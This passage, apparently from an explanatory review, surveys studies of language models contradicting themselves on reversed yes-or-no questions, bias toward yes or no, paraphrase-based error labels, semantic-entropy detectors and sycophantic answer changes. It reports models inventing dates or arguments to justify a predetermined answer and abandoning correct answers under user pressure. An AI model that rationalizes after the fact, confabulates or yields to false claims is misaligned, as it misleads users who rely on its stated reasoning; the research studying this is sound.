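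Small changes to the example show why the flagged rate is not a count of contradictory pairs. The last column gives the chance that someone who asks each question once gets the same answer to both.

| Yes answers, Alder question | Yes answers, Birch question | Yes answers in the group | Flagged? | Chance of a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 58% | Yes | 66% |
| 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 52% | No, the group has no clear leaning | 66% |
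| 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 44% | No, the group leans towards no | 66% |
| 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 58% | No, the accuracy gap is 30 points | 54% |
| 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 58% | No, the accuracy gap is zero | 50% |

A model that answered every question by tossing a coin would contradict itself on half of the pairs, but almost none of those pairs would meet the conditions for being flagged. The flagged rate measures only strong, repeated leanings, so a user will probably see contradictions more often than it suggests.

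The rate also depends on the thresholds the researchers chose. GPT-4o-mini's rate ranges from 9.1% under a strict combination to 18.1% under a loose one. Models with high rates stay well above models with low rates in both cases, though the order changes among some of the models with the lowest rates.

### Results for 16 models and settings

| Model | Flagged pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
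| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base model) | 3.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of thinking | 0.25% |
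| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

The lowest rate, 0.04%, is two pairs out of 4,834. If about 2% of the pairs are ambiguous, that is nearly 100 pairs, more than the total number flagged for any model with a rate below 2%. Ambiguity could in principle explain most of the flags at the bottom of the table, but it cannot explain GPT-4o-mini's 13.49%. (Three of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini.)

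Claude 3.7 Sonnet had fewer flagged pairs with a short thinking budget than with a long one, partly because it abstained more often. It gave at least one "unknown" reply to 27.1% of the questions with a budget of 1,024 tokens, and to 6.5% with 64,000. Arcuschin and colleagues read some of the longer replies and found that the model had invented reasons to answer yes or no to questions it had declined to answer with the short budget.

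The base model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave contradictory answers at a higher rate than the chat-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct under every combination of thresholds the paper reports. So models can contradict themselves without chat tuning. The comparison can't show how much tuning helps, because Llama 3.3 is a later release and the two models received different prompts. The researchers showed the base model five example responses, built from Llama 3.3's answers, so that it would answer in the right form.

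These models all date from 2024 or 2025. Later studies, described below, find that newer models also lean towards yes or no, but those studies used moral and logical questions, so they don't show how often current models contradict themselves on narrow trivia.

### The Ajay River and the Salar de Arizaro

The Ajay is a river in India, at about 23° north, and the Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina, at about 24° south. When asked whether the Ajay is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 replies. It typically reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern.

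When asked whether the salt flat is south of the Ajay, the model still answered no in 126 of 200 replies. It often located both correctly but argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. It had not made this argument in response to the reversed question.

A person who asked each question once would get "no" to both about 62% of the time. Either explanation might seem reasonable to someone who had not read the other.

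"South of" could be unclear for places so far apart, so the researchers wrote 2,650 new pairs in which places compared north to south had nearly the same longitude and places compared east to west had nearly the same latitude. They tested six models, not including Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o-mini still had 9.06% of its pairs flagged and Claude 3.5 Haiku 4.72%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o had none.

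### Changed facts, switched arguments and flipped answers

Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies about the river are an example of a switched argument. Gemini 1.5 Pro also switched arguments when it was asked whether one California ZIP code is further west than another. It answered yes to both this question and the reversed one, but some replies to the first said that ZIP codes rise from west to east, and some replies to the second said that they rise from east to west.

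In other pairs, the model changes the facts it gives. When the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking, whether the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, it answered yes in all 25 replies. When they asked whether *Puratchikkaaran* came out later than *Taal*, it answered yes in 23 of 25. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999, but it dated *Puratchikkaaran* before or after 1999, whichever made the answer yes. One reply gave 1990 and another gave 2013.

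The model seems not to have learned the date. When the researchers asked for the date directly, the model without extended thinking replied that it didn't know. With extended thinking, it gave dates ranging from 1987 to 2013. Some doubt appeared in 32% of its thinking on the paired questions but in none of its final replies, so a user who read only those replies would have seen confident errors.

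In a flipped answer, the model reasons soundly but states the wrong conclusion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave one such answer when asked whether Belknap County, New Hampshire, is west of Newport County, Rhode Island. It placed Newport County on Rhode Island's eastern coast and Belknap west of that coast, but then concluded that Belknap is further east.

A model grader sorted the flagged pairs by these patterns. One pair can show several, so the rows add up to more than 100%.

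| Model | Changed facts | Switched arguments | Flipped answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 78% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36% | 76% | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended thinking | 14% | 8% | 94% |
| Qwen 32B | 99% | 19% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base model) | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 88% | 41% | 18% |

Graders agreed only moderately on these categories, so small differences mean little. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen 32B clearly tend to fail in different ways. Qwen nearly always changes a fact between its two replies, which a user could catch by comparing them. Claude usually reasons correctly and then gives the wrong final answer, so a user who reads the reasoning may be better informed than one who skips to the answer.

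### Does the model lean towards an answer or recall different facts?

Arcuschin and colleagues think that certain types of question make a model lean towards yes or no before it starts to reason, and that the reasoning then justifies that answer. They call this implicit post-hoc rationalization. They also consider a rival explanation, that the wording changes which facts the model recalls. The model could then reason correctly from different facts and still contradict itself.

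The flagged pairs alone can't show whether the model picked facts to fit its answer, because the researchers chose pairs that matched a group-wide leaning, and a question's wording could also produce that leaning by affecting what the model recalls. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, answered yes when asked whether *The Great Hunt* is longer than *House of Leaves*, and also when asked the reverse. It gave *House of Leaves* about 700 pages each time. It usually gave *The Great Hunt* more than 800 pages when that book came first in the question, but about 600 when it came second. The model may have leaned towards yes and produced page counts to fit, or it may have given a higher number to whichever book came first.

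Asking whether the first book is shorter can help separate these possibilities. A model that leans towards yes would still say yes, whereas one that always treats the first book as longer would say no. Neither explanation fits every topic. Arcuschin and colleagues report that leanings depend on both the topic and the direction of the comparison, but are similar in both directions on some topics.

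To check whether Llama 3.3 70B Instruct leans toward yes or no before it starts reasoning, the researchers recorded its internal activity while it read the questions. They then fitted linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict from this activity how often the model says yes to each type of question. The best probe accounted for about 67% of the variation on topics not used to fit it.

This shows that some information about the leaning is present before the model writes a word. But the figure comes from one model, and it is probably somewhat too high because it is the best result from many combinations of layer and prompt position. The probe predicts an average for a type of question, not the answer to a particular one. The same internal activity might affect which facts the model recalls, but to show that it causes the answers, researchers would have to change it and see whether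 the answers changed.

As another check, the researchers increased the number of answers to 100 per question for the pairs already flagged in the eight models with the lowest rates. On average, 76% of those pairs still met the conditions, so most were not flukes of a small sample. But a stable contradiction could result from either a leaning or a stable difference in recall.

They also repeated the experiment with a prompt that let the model answer "N/A" if neither yes nor no was clearly correct. ChatGPT-4o's rate fell from 0.49% to 0.06% and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 7.42% to 4.76%. GPT-4o-mini's fell only slightly, from 13.49% to 12.81%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose slightly, from 1.84% to 2.01%. Being forced to choose therefore explains part of the rate for some models, but little of GPT-4o-mini's.

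The best evidence against the recall explanation comes from pairs in which the facts stay the same. Among the eight models with at least 30 flagged pairs, a median of 18% of those pairs had switched arguments but unchanged facts. Recall also doesn't easily explain flipped answers, since the model has already made the right comparison.

A median of 52% of the flagged pairs showed changed facts but no switched arguments, and for these the rival explanation remains plausible. It fits one of the paper's examples well. When GPT-4o was asked whether Zhao E died earlier than Bernard degli Uberti, it described Zhao E as a woman of the Eastern Han dynasty in all ten replies. When the question named Bernard first, it described her as a twelfth-century poet in six of ten replies and as an empress in another. It still answered this reversed question correctly, with a no, seven times out of ten. Because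 the change of identity did not usually lead to a yes, a leaning towards yes is a weaker explanation for it.

In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found support for both explanations. They asked ten open models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for the length of each river. Comparing a model's own numbers would have given the right answer more often than its choices did. The order of the names was the strongest superficial influence they tested. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model tended to choose.

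When the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points. But in many of the replies that Lehmann and colleagues read, the model seemed to choose an answer before it mentioned any numbers, as the leaning explanation predicts. In others, the numbers differed from those the model had given when asked directly, as the recall explanation predicts. Both explanations are probably partly right. Asking a model for each date or length separately and comparing them by hand is likely to work better than asking it to compare them.

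### Yes-or-no bias in older and newer models

Researchers had noticed similar leanings before the reversed-pair experiment. Song, Yu and Yoon (2024), in *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, gave three models a passage and a statement to judge as true or false. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, wrongly rejected 47% of true statements and wrongly accepted 22% of false ones. For GPT-4, the figures were 26% and 18%. When one question asked whether quartz could be useful to humans in a world without plants or oxygen, ChatGPT rejected both the statement that the answer is yes and the statement that the answer is no. These models are now old, and the experiment did not test their memory because they had a passage to consult.

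The same team studied closed-book questions in Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*. They first sorted questions by whether each of four models knew the answer, believed a wrong one or did not know. They then asked each question in two forms, one that called for yes or no and one that offered two options to choose from. For each form, they calculated $\Delta$, the accuracy on questions whose correct answer is no minus the accuracy on questions whose correct answer is yes. Their measure of negative bias is

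$$\mathrm{NBS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{yes-no}} - \Delta_{\text{choice}}\right)$$

A positive score means that a model favors "no" more when it has to say the word than when it picks an equivalent option. On questions the models could not answer, the score was positive in 24 of 28 combinations of model and question set. The bias was weaker when the models knew the answer or believed a wrong one. A "no" to a question about an obscure fact may therefore mean only that the model has no information about it.

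Offering "Unanswerable" as a reply generally reduced the bias, because the models dropped more of their noes than their yeses. On questions beyond its knowledge, Qwen2.5 7B changed about 94% of its noes to "Unanswerable", but only 30% to 46% of its yeses. However, the models also dropped some correct answers. Step-by-step reasoning usually made the bias worse.

Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how question format affects models' answers about legal texts. Replacing a neutral choice between A and B with an English yes-or-no question raised the number of answers equivalent to no by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. For all but one model, "no" answers also increased when the question asked whether the model disagreed, even though answering "no" then means agreeing.

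Some models lean towards yes rather than no. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models simple logic questions in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. For example, they stated that a man must be at a party, then asked whether it is true that he will probably be there. Fifteen models leaned towards yes and 14 towards no, some only slightly.

Overall accuracy can hide such a leaning. Qwen3 0.6B got 54.8% of the questions right by saying yes to nearly all of them. Hasan and colleagues therefore score each model by its weaker side:

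$$\text{floor} = \min(\text{accuracy when yes is correct},\ \text{accuracy when no is correct})$$

A model that always says yes scores 0, and random guessing gives 0.5. Only nine of the 29 models beat 0.5, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.642 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.570. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.455, and Qwen3 0.6B scored 0.095. The researchers disabled or minimized written reasoning where they could, so the models may do better in ordinary use.

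In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested even newer models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on moral dilemmas. The dilemmas have no agreed answers, but a model that approves of an action should not also oppose it. On Huang's scale, 1 means always saying yes to both a question and its reverse, −1 means always saying no to both, and 0 means no leaning toward either answer.

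Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking scored −0.91. Huang varied the order of the options and attributed −0.70 of this score to the word "no" itself and −0.21 to a preference for the option printed last. GPT-5.6 Luna at its lowest reasoning setting looked almost unbiased when the options were yes and no, scoring −0.08, but it scored 0.42 when letters replaced the words, favouring whichever letter stood for the affirmative answer. A model can therefore seem consistent on reversed yes-or-no questions and still contradict itself when the same options have different labels.

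Opus 5 showed only small biases at its maximum reasoning setting, but several clear ones without extended thinking. Newer models were not reliably less biased than older ones. It is uncertain how far these results apply to factual questions. If a model has learned a date, that information favors one answer, whereas a moral dilemma may leave more room for the question's format to affect the answer.

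### Questions that contain "not"

Negating a question also reverses it, and negation used to confuse models badly. According to Hasan and colleagues, Truong and colleagues found in 2023 that models such as GPT-3 often missed negation. Larger models did no better, and sometimes did worse, unless they were instruction-tuned. García-Ferrero and colleagues found similar weaknesses the same year using about 400,000 sentences.

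Current models still have trouble with some forms of reversed questions. When Hasan and colleagues asked "Is it incorrect that...?" or "Is it invalid to conclude that...?", the 29 models were right 52.3% of the time on average. When the questions used "not correct" or "not valid" instead, average accuracy fell to 33.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 78.1% to 20.8%.

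Scores so far below chance suggest that the models were interpreting the question differently from the researchers, not guessing. "Is it not correct that he will be there?" often invites agreement in ordinary English, so a person might also say yes to mean that he will. Sonnet 4.6 answered yes to 84.5% of the "not" questions, compared with 23.5% of the "incorrect" and "invalid" ones. Some of these replies may be misunderstandings, but they will still mislead a user who takes the yes literally. Asking the question without a negative is safer.

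### Moore's paradox

In the reversed-pair experiment, a model answers each question without seeing its answer to the other. It might do better if it saw both parts of an inconsistent statement together. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) tested something close to this with Moore's paradox. The paradox is that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since people are often unaware of rain, yet nobody can sensibly assert it.

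They asked 12 models whether such sentences made sense when spoken by an imaginary person called Robin. Nearly all rated them as people do, less sensible than an ordinary sentence but more sensible than an outright contradiction such as "The side gate is closed, but it isn't." When Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and then adding a comment, the share of sentences that models accepted rose by an average of 40 percentage points if they didn't write out their reasoning and 53 if they did.

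The models were less good at keeping their own judgements consistent. Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations and asked the models how likely Robin was to say the paradoxical sentence in each. Separately, they told the models that Robin had said it and asked which situations Robin might be in. A consistent model would choose only situations where it had judged that Robin might say the sentence.

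Most models also chose situations that they had ruled out. On average, each model family accepted between 2% and 34% of the ruled-out situations without written reasoning, and between 27% and 58% with it. In their reasoning, the models often applied a remembered rule about the paradox instead of working out what Robin would say, and the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning about the sentences. Although these judgements concern an imaginary speaker rather than obscure facts, they show that a model can recognise an incoherent statement and still give inconsistent answers.

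## Experiments with reworded and repeated questions

Unlike reversing a yes-or-no question, rewording or repeating a question doesn't change its correct answer, so any change in the model's answer must come from the new wording or from chance. Researchers use these changes in the model's answers to sort errors into types and to flag answers that are probably wrong.

### Three labels for a wrong answer

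Kim and colleagues ask a question in its original form and then under many other conditions, which change the wording, the instructions or the decoding settings but add no information. If the model gets the original question wrong, they label the error by looking at all the replies together:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Semantic illusion:}\quad & \exists c:\ \mathrm{correct}(c)=1\\
\text{Expressed uncertainty:}\quad & \forall c:\ \mathrm{correct}(c)=0 \ \text{ and }\ \exists c:\ \mathrm{unc}(c)=1\\
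\text{Confabulation:}\quad & \forall c:\ \mathrm{correct}(c)=0 \ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{unc}(c)=0
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $c$ is any condition, including the original one. The value of $\mathrm{correct}(c)$ is 1 if the reply is right, and $\mathrm{unc}(c)$ is 1 if the model abstains or expresses doubt.

Suppose a model dates the imaginary town to 1848 instead of 1852. If it gives 1852 under any other condition, the error is a semantic illusion. If it never gives 1852 but says at least once that it doesn't know, the error is labeled expressed uncertainty. If it always gives a wrong year and never expresses doubt, the error is a confabulation, even if the wrong year changes.

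The terms "confabulation" and "semantic illusion" both come from research on people. In medicine, patients confabulate when they produce false memories without meaning to deceive, often after brain damage. The classic semantic illusion is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's.

The team tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on closed-book questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA, an older trivia collection. They used 30 paraphrases of each question, three instructions such as "Return a concise answer only", and five decoding settings. About ten paraphrases were enough to produce fairly stable labels, which agreed with the labels from all 30 paraphrases at a kappa of about 0.8.

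A confabulation label is always provisional, because another rewording of the question might produce the right answer. Even a model that fails every time may still have learned the fact. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a model encodes an answer perfectly but is very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated sampling.

### Permission to say "I don't know"

Kim and colleagues labelled the errors twice. The first time, they used only the three instructions that ask for an answer. The second time, they added a fourth, which ends "If uncertain, say: I don't know." These are the shares of all errors, using ten paraphrases:

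| Label | Answer-only instructions | With permission to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

Most of the confabulations therefore depended on instructions that left no room for doubt. The reduction of nearly nine in ten when the model was allowed to abstain may not hold in ordinary use. A single "I don't know" under any condition relabels a question as expressed uncertainty, even if the model answered it wrongly and confidently almost every time. Semantic illusions, the largest group, did not become less common.

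The team also ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors. The methods saw only the original questions, not the rewordings or the labels. Seven of them rely on some measure of the model's uncertainty, with these average results:

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed, answer-only labels | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Errors missed, labels with permission | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
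| Detected errors corrected, answer-only labels | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Detected errors corrected, labels with permission | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

The methods were best at catching replies in which the model had already shown some doubt, where users need them least. They missed half of the confabulations that remained after the model was allowed to abstain. However, the miss rates varied so much between methods that differences of a few points mean little.

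The gap in correction is much clearer. Some gap is expected, since a semantic illusion is by definition an error that a change of conditions can fix. Kim and colleagues reply that the gap also appears with methods that do no rewording. Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations, far more than other methods did, but they too did better on semantic illusions.

The percentages may not hold for leading models, which have learned many more facts and receive different training on when to abstain. Kim and colleagues checked whether the labels were stable on three other models, but the largest, Gemma 3 27B, is also small by current standards.

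### Does one correct rewording show knowledge?

Kim and colleagues count a fact as accessible to a model if the model answers correctly under any condition. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, make the same assumption. They argue that a model asked for the capital of France would have thousands of cities to choose from, so a correct answer is unlikely to be luck.

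That argument depends on how many answers are plausible. If a model guesses blindly among $n$ equally likely answers, the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ independent tries is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^k$$

| Plausible answers | Ten tries | Thirty tries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (yes or no) | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 20 (a year within two decades) | 40% | 79% |
| 365 (a birthday) | 2.7% | 7.9% |

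One correct answer to a reworded yes-or-no question is therefore no evidence of knowledge, while one correct birthday in ten tries is fairly good evidence. But the full test combines thirty paraphrases, three instructions and five decoding settings, for a total of 450 tries, and 450 independent guesses would include the right birthday about 71% of the time. The chance of a lucky match should be lower than that in practice, because a model often repeats the same guess.

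Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases did not hint at the correct answer. On average, the new wording barely changed the probability that the model assigned to that answer. This rules out hints as the main explanation, but not lucky guesses.

The success rate across rewordings is more informative than a single success. For semantic illusions, the median rate was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama, or about five and four correct answers across 30 paraphrases. A blind guess at a birthday succeeds 0.3% of the time, so a rate of 13% on such a question would show that the model had learned something. But a model that had narrowed the answer to six or eight candidates and picked at random would do about as well. It is therefore often more accurate to say that a model has partial knowledge than that it has knowledge the wording failed to bring out.

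Either way, ten independent tries at a 13% success rate have a 75% chance of including the correct answer, but nothing shows the user which answer is correct.

### Stable scores and changing answers

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1, on reworded questions from SimpleQA and other sets. Another model wrote the paraphrases, and the team discarded any that stayed too close to the original wording or changed the question's meaning. Human annotators agreed with the meaning check on 96.9% of the SimpleQA pairs they examined. The tested models used greedy decoding so that random sampling would not change their answers.

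GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the original SimpleQA questions correctly and averaged 37.4% across wordings, but it answered only 25.0% correctly under every wording. It failed at least one rewording of about a third of the questions it had originally answered correctly. GPT-4o fell from 19.8% to 7.6% by the same stricter standard. These figures may understate how often the answers changed, because two different wrong dates both count as "incorrect".

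Taking the most common label across wordings gave GPT-4.1 a score of 38.4%, almost the same as its original score. Voting corrected some wrong answers but replaced about as many correct ones with wrong ones. If the correct answer were usually present and the original wording had hidden it, voting should have helped more.

The team also asked models to write their own paraphrases before answering. Accuracy rose for six of the seven models tested, which Faghih and colleagues interpret as the models recovering hidden knowledge. But the net score fell for five of them.

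| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | −10.6 → −8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | −4.6 → −0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | −30.3 → −55.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | −45.6 → −72.3 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo gained about three correct answers and 29 wrong ones per 100 questions. It had mostly stopped abstaining and started guessing. GPT-4o was the only model to lose accuracy, but its net score improved because it abstained more.

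### Detecting errors by asking again

A user who cannot check an answer can at least ask again and see whether it changes. SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul and colleagues published in 2023, automates this by comparing a reply with further samples from the same model. It treats claims that the other samples do not support as suspect. Mündler and colleagues objected that such methods need tens of samples, while their own needs only two sentences. The two-answer safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA also relies on disagreement.

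Software needs a way to tell real disagreement from mere differences in wording. Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy for this purpose in 2023, and a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed it further. The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), for example, takes ten samples at temperature 1.
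2. Sort the answers into clusters by meaning. A second model judges whether one answer implies another, and two answers share a cluster only if each implies the other.
3. Calculate the entropy of the clusters, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread among them.

In the simplest version, which *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, $p_k$ is the share of answers in cluster $k$, and the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

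Ten answers about the founding of the imaginary town might look like this:

| Cluster | Answers | $p_k$ | $-p_k \ln p_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1848 | "1848" (three times), "In 1848", "Settlers founded it in 1848" | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 1852 | "1852" (twice), "The town dates from 1852" | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 1861 | "1861", "It was in 1861" | 0.2 | 0.32 |

The entropy is about 1.03. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if all ten differed, so 1.03 is a clear warning. The user cannot identify the right date from the entropy, and the most common answer here is wrong.

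Vague answers complicate the clustering. If one of the two replies in the 1861 cluster had been "In the nineteenth century", it would need its own cluster, because 1861 implies the nineteenth century but not the other way round. The entropy would rise to 1.17, even though the vague reply contradicts none of the others.

Researchers often score such detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compared four signals on SimpleQA Verified. Their own method places a neutral sentence before the question. For example, they told models that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career, then asked which EP Rosalía released in 2019. They averaged the results over 16 models.

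| Signal | AUROC | Average gap between signal and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.49 | 78 points |
| Agreement across paraphrases | 0.77 | 41 points |
| Agreement across repeats | 0.79 | 39 points |
| Agreement after a neutral sentence | 0.82 | 17 points |

Repeating the question worked about as well as rewording it, and both worked far better than asking the model how confident it was. However, the gaps in the last column show that the rate of agreement is a poor estimate of the chance of being right. An answer that appears nine times in ten is more likely to be correct than one that appears three times in ten, but on questions this hard, its chance of being correct may be much lower than 90%.

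### Errors that a model repeats every time

If all ten answers in the example had been "1848", the entropy would have been 0 and the detector would not have flagged them. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all gave the same wrong answer.

On errors that varied between samples, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 across four models and two sets of questions. On self-consistent errors, its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54. Scores can fall below 0.5 because correct answers sometimes vary between samples and self-consistent errors by definition hardly do, so the method can give correct answers higher entropy than wrong ones.

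Larger models do not seem to make fewer self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues compared Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeating a question may therefore expose a smaller share of a larger model's errors.

Asking a different model may help more than asking the same one again. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error every time. The two models would disagree on many of the remaining questions, though Llama did not get all of them right.

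Models can also make highly confident errors about facts they usually get right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) started with questions that a model had repeatedly answered correctly. They put text before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and looked for new errors. They measured certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy, and chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

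Between 10% and 40% of the errors were on the "certain" side of the cut-off, in both base and chat-tuned models. When the team used a second introduction, a story about two students, Alice and Bob, many of the same questions again produced highly confident errors, so these errors were not just random noise. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by 27%, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen errors. In such cases, ten repeats of the question with the same introduction might all give the same wrong answer, while the model would answer the plain question correctly.

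Sampling at a lower temperature can hide more errors. *HACK* (2025) found more high-certainty errors in Mistral models at temperature 0.5 than at temperature 1.

Long replies cause a further problem, because each new sentence builds on the ones before it. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied false claims in long answers by four Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run, and there were almost four times as many of these later claims. If a model has given the wrong birthplace for a person, it may readily add a made-up school in the same town. Asking for each fact in a new conversation avoids this effect.

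### When the conversation suggests a wrong answer

A model that gives the same correct answer every time can still change it when the prompt contains misleading context. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) picked 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly in all 30 samples. After they added misleading context, accuracy fell to 33.8%. In one example, the model consistently and correctly named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when other speakers in the prompt agreed on that name.

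Answers were more stable when the model also knew related facts. Xu and colleagues asked several questions related to each correct answer, such as other details of Viana's career, and ranked the facts by how well the model answered those questions. Under pressure from other speakers, accuracy fell by 17.6% for the top 35% of facts and by 28.8% for the bottom 35%. Narrow trivia are likely to rank near the bottom, since a model that has barely learned a fact has probably learned little about related ones.

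In a chat, the misleading claim usually comes from the user. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?", which adds no information about the subject. They changed 15% to 34% of their answers when the user asserted something false.

*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) distinguishes models that drop a correct answer under pressure from models that never had one. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) finds that models tend to keep their answers when they can check the user's claim, and to follow the user when checking takes a lot of effort and they have no verified answer. An obscure date in a closed-book question is hard to check, so "When did settlers found the town?" is a safer question than "Settlers founded the town in 1848, didn't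 they?"

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, studied what happens after a model gives in to a user pushing a wrong answer. They started with 1,500 factual questions and, for each model, kept those it answered correctly in two wordings. A simulated user then pushed a plausible wrong answer in four steps: a contradiction, a confident assertion, repeated insistence and an appeal to authority. The table covers four of the eight small models the researchers ran on their own computers. The last column shows how many correct answers the models gave when asked the questions again in the same conversation.

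| Model | Questions kept | Accepted the false answer | Correct when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 313 | 95.8% | 24 of 300 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 67 | 92.5% | 62 of 62 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 241 | 82.6% | 185 of 199 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 287 | 55.4% | 143 of 159 |

Llama and the DeepSeek model accepted false claims about equally often, but the DeepSeek model always returned to the correct answer afterwards, and Llama usually did not. A model that accepts a false claim has therefore not necessarily lost access to the fact.

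These acceptance rates depend heavily on how the user argues. The team wrote 12 other one-message challenges and compared them with a standard contradiction. On average, these lowered acceptance by 13 percentage points for Qwen 3.5 4B, 22 for Llama 3.2 3B and 29 for DeepSeek-R1 8B. In another test, Qwen 3.5 4B accepted the false answer 27 points more often when the arguments were spread over several turns than when they all came in the last message. For the other two models in that test, the difference was not statistically clear.

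To find out what made the error persist, Dutta and colleagues changed the earlier messages in 46 conversations in which Llama 3.2 3B had given in, then asked the same final question.

| What remained of the conversation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| All of it, including the pressure and the false answer | 16 of 46 |
| The original question and the model's correct answer | 32 of 46 |
| The original question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 of 46 |
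| Nothing | 41 of 46 |

Clearing the history helped this model a great deal, but the researchers found no clear benefit for the Qwen and DeepSeek models in the same test. They also found no clear benefit for six larger models that they reached through online services. Those six models had accepted false answers 87 times. They answered correctly 79 times when asked again in the same conversation, compared with 75 times in a new one.

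The exact figures are uncertain. An earlier run of the full-history condition gave 7 correct answers out of 46 instead of 16. The researchers also checked 690 of their machine-written test items by hand and kept 457. When they repeated the main test on 300 checked questions, Llama 3.2 3B still accepted 93.3% of the false answers and Qwen 3.5 9B accepted 40.7%.

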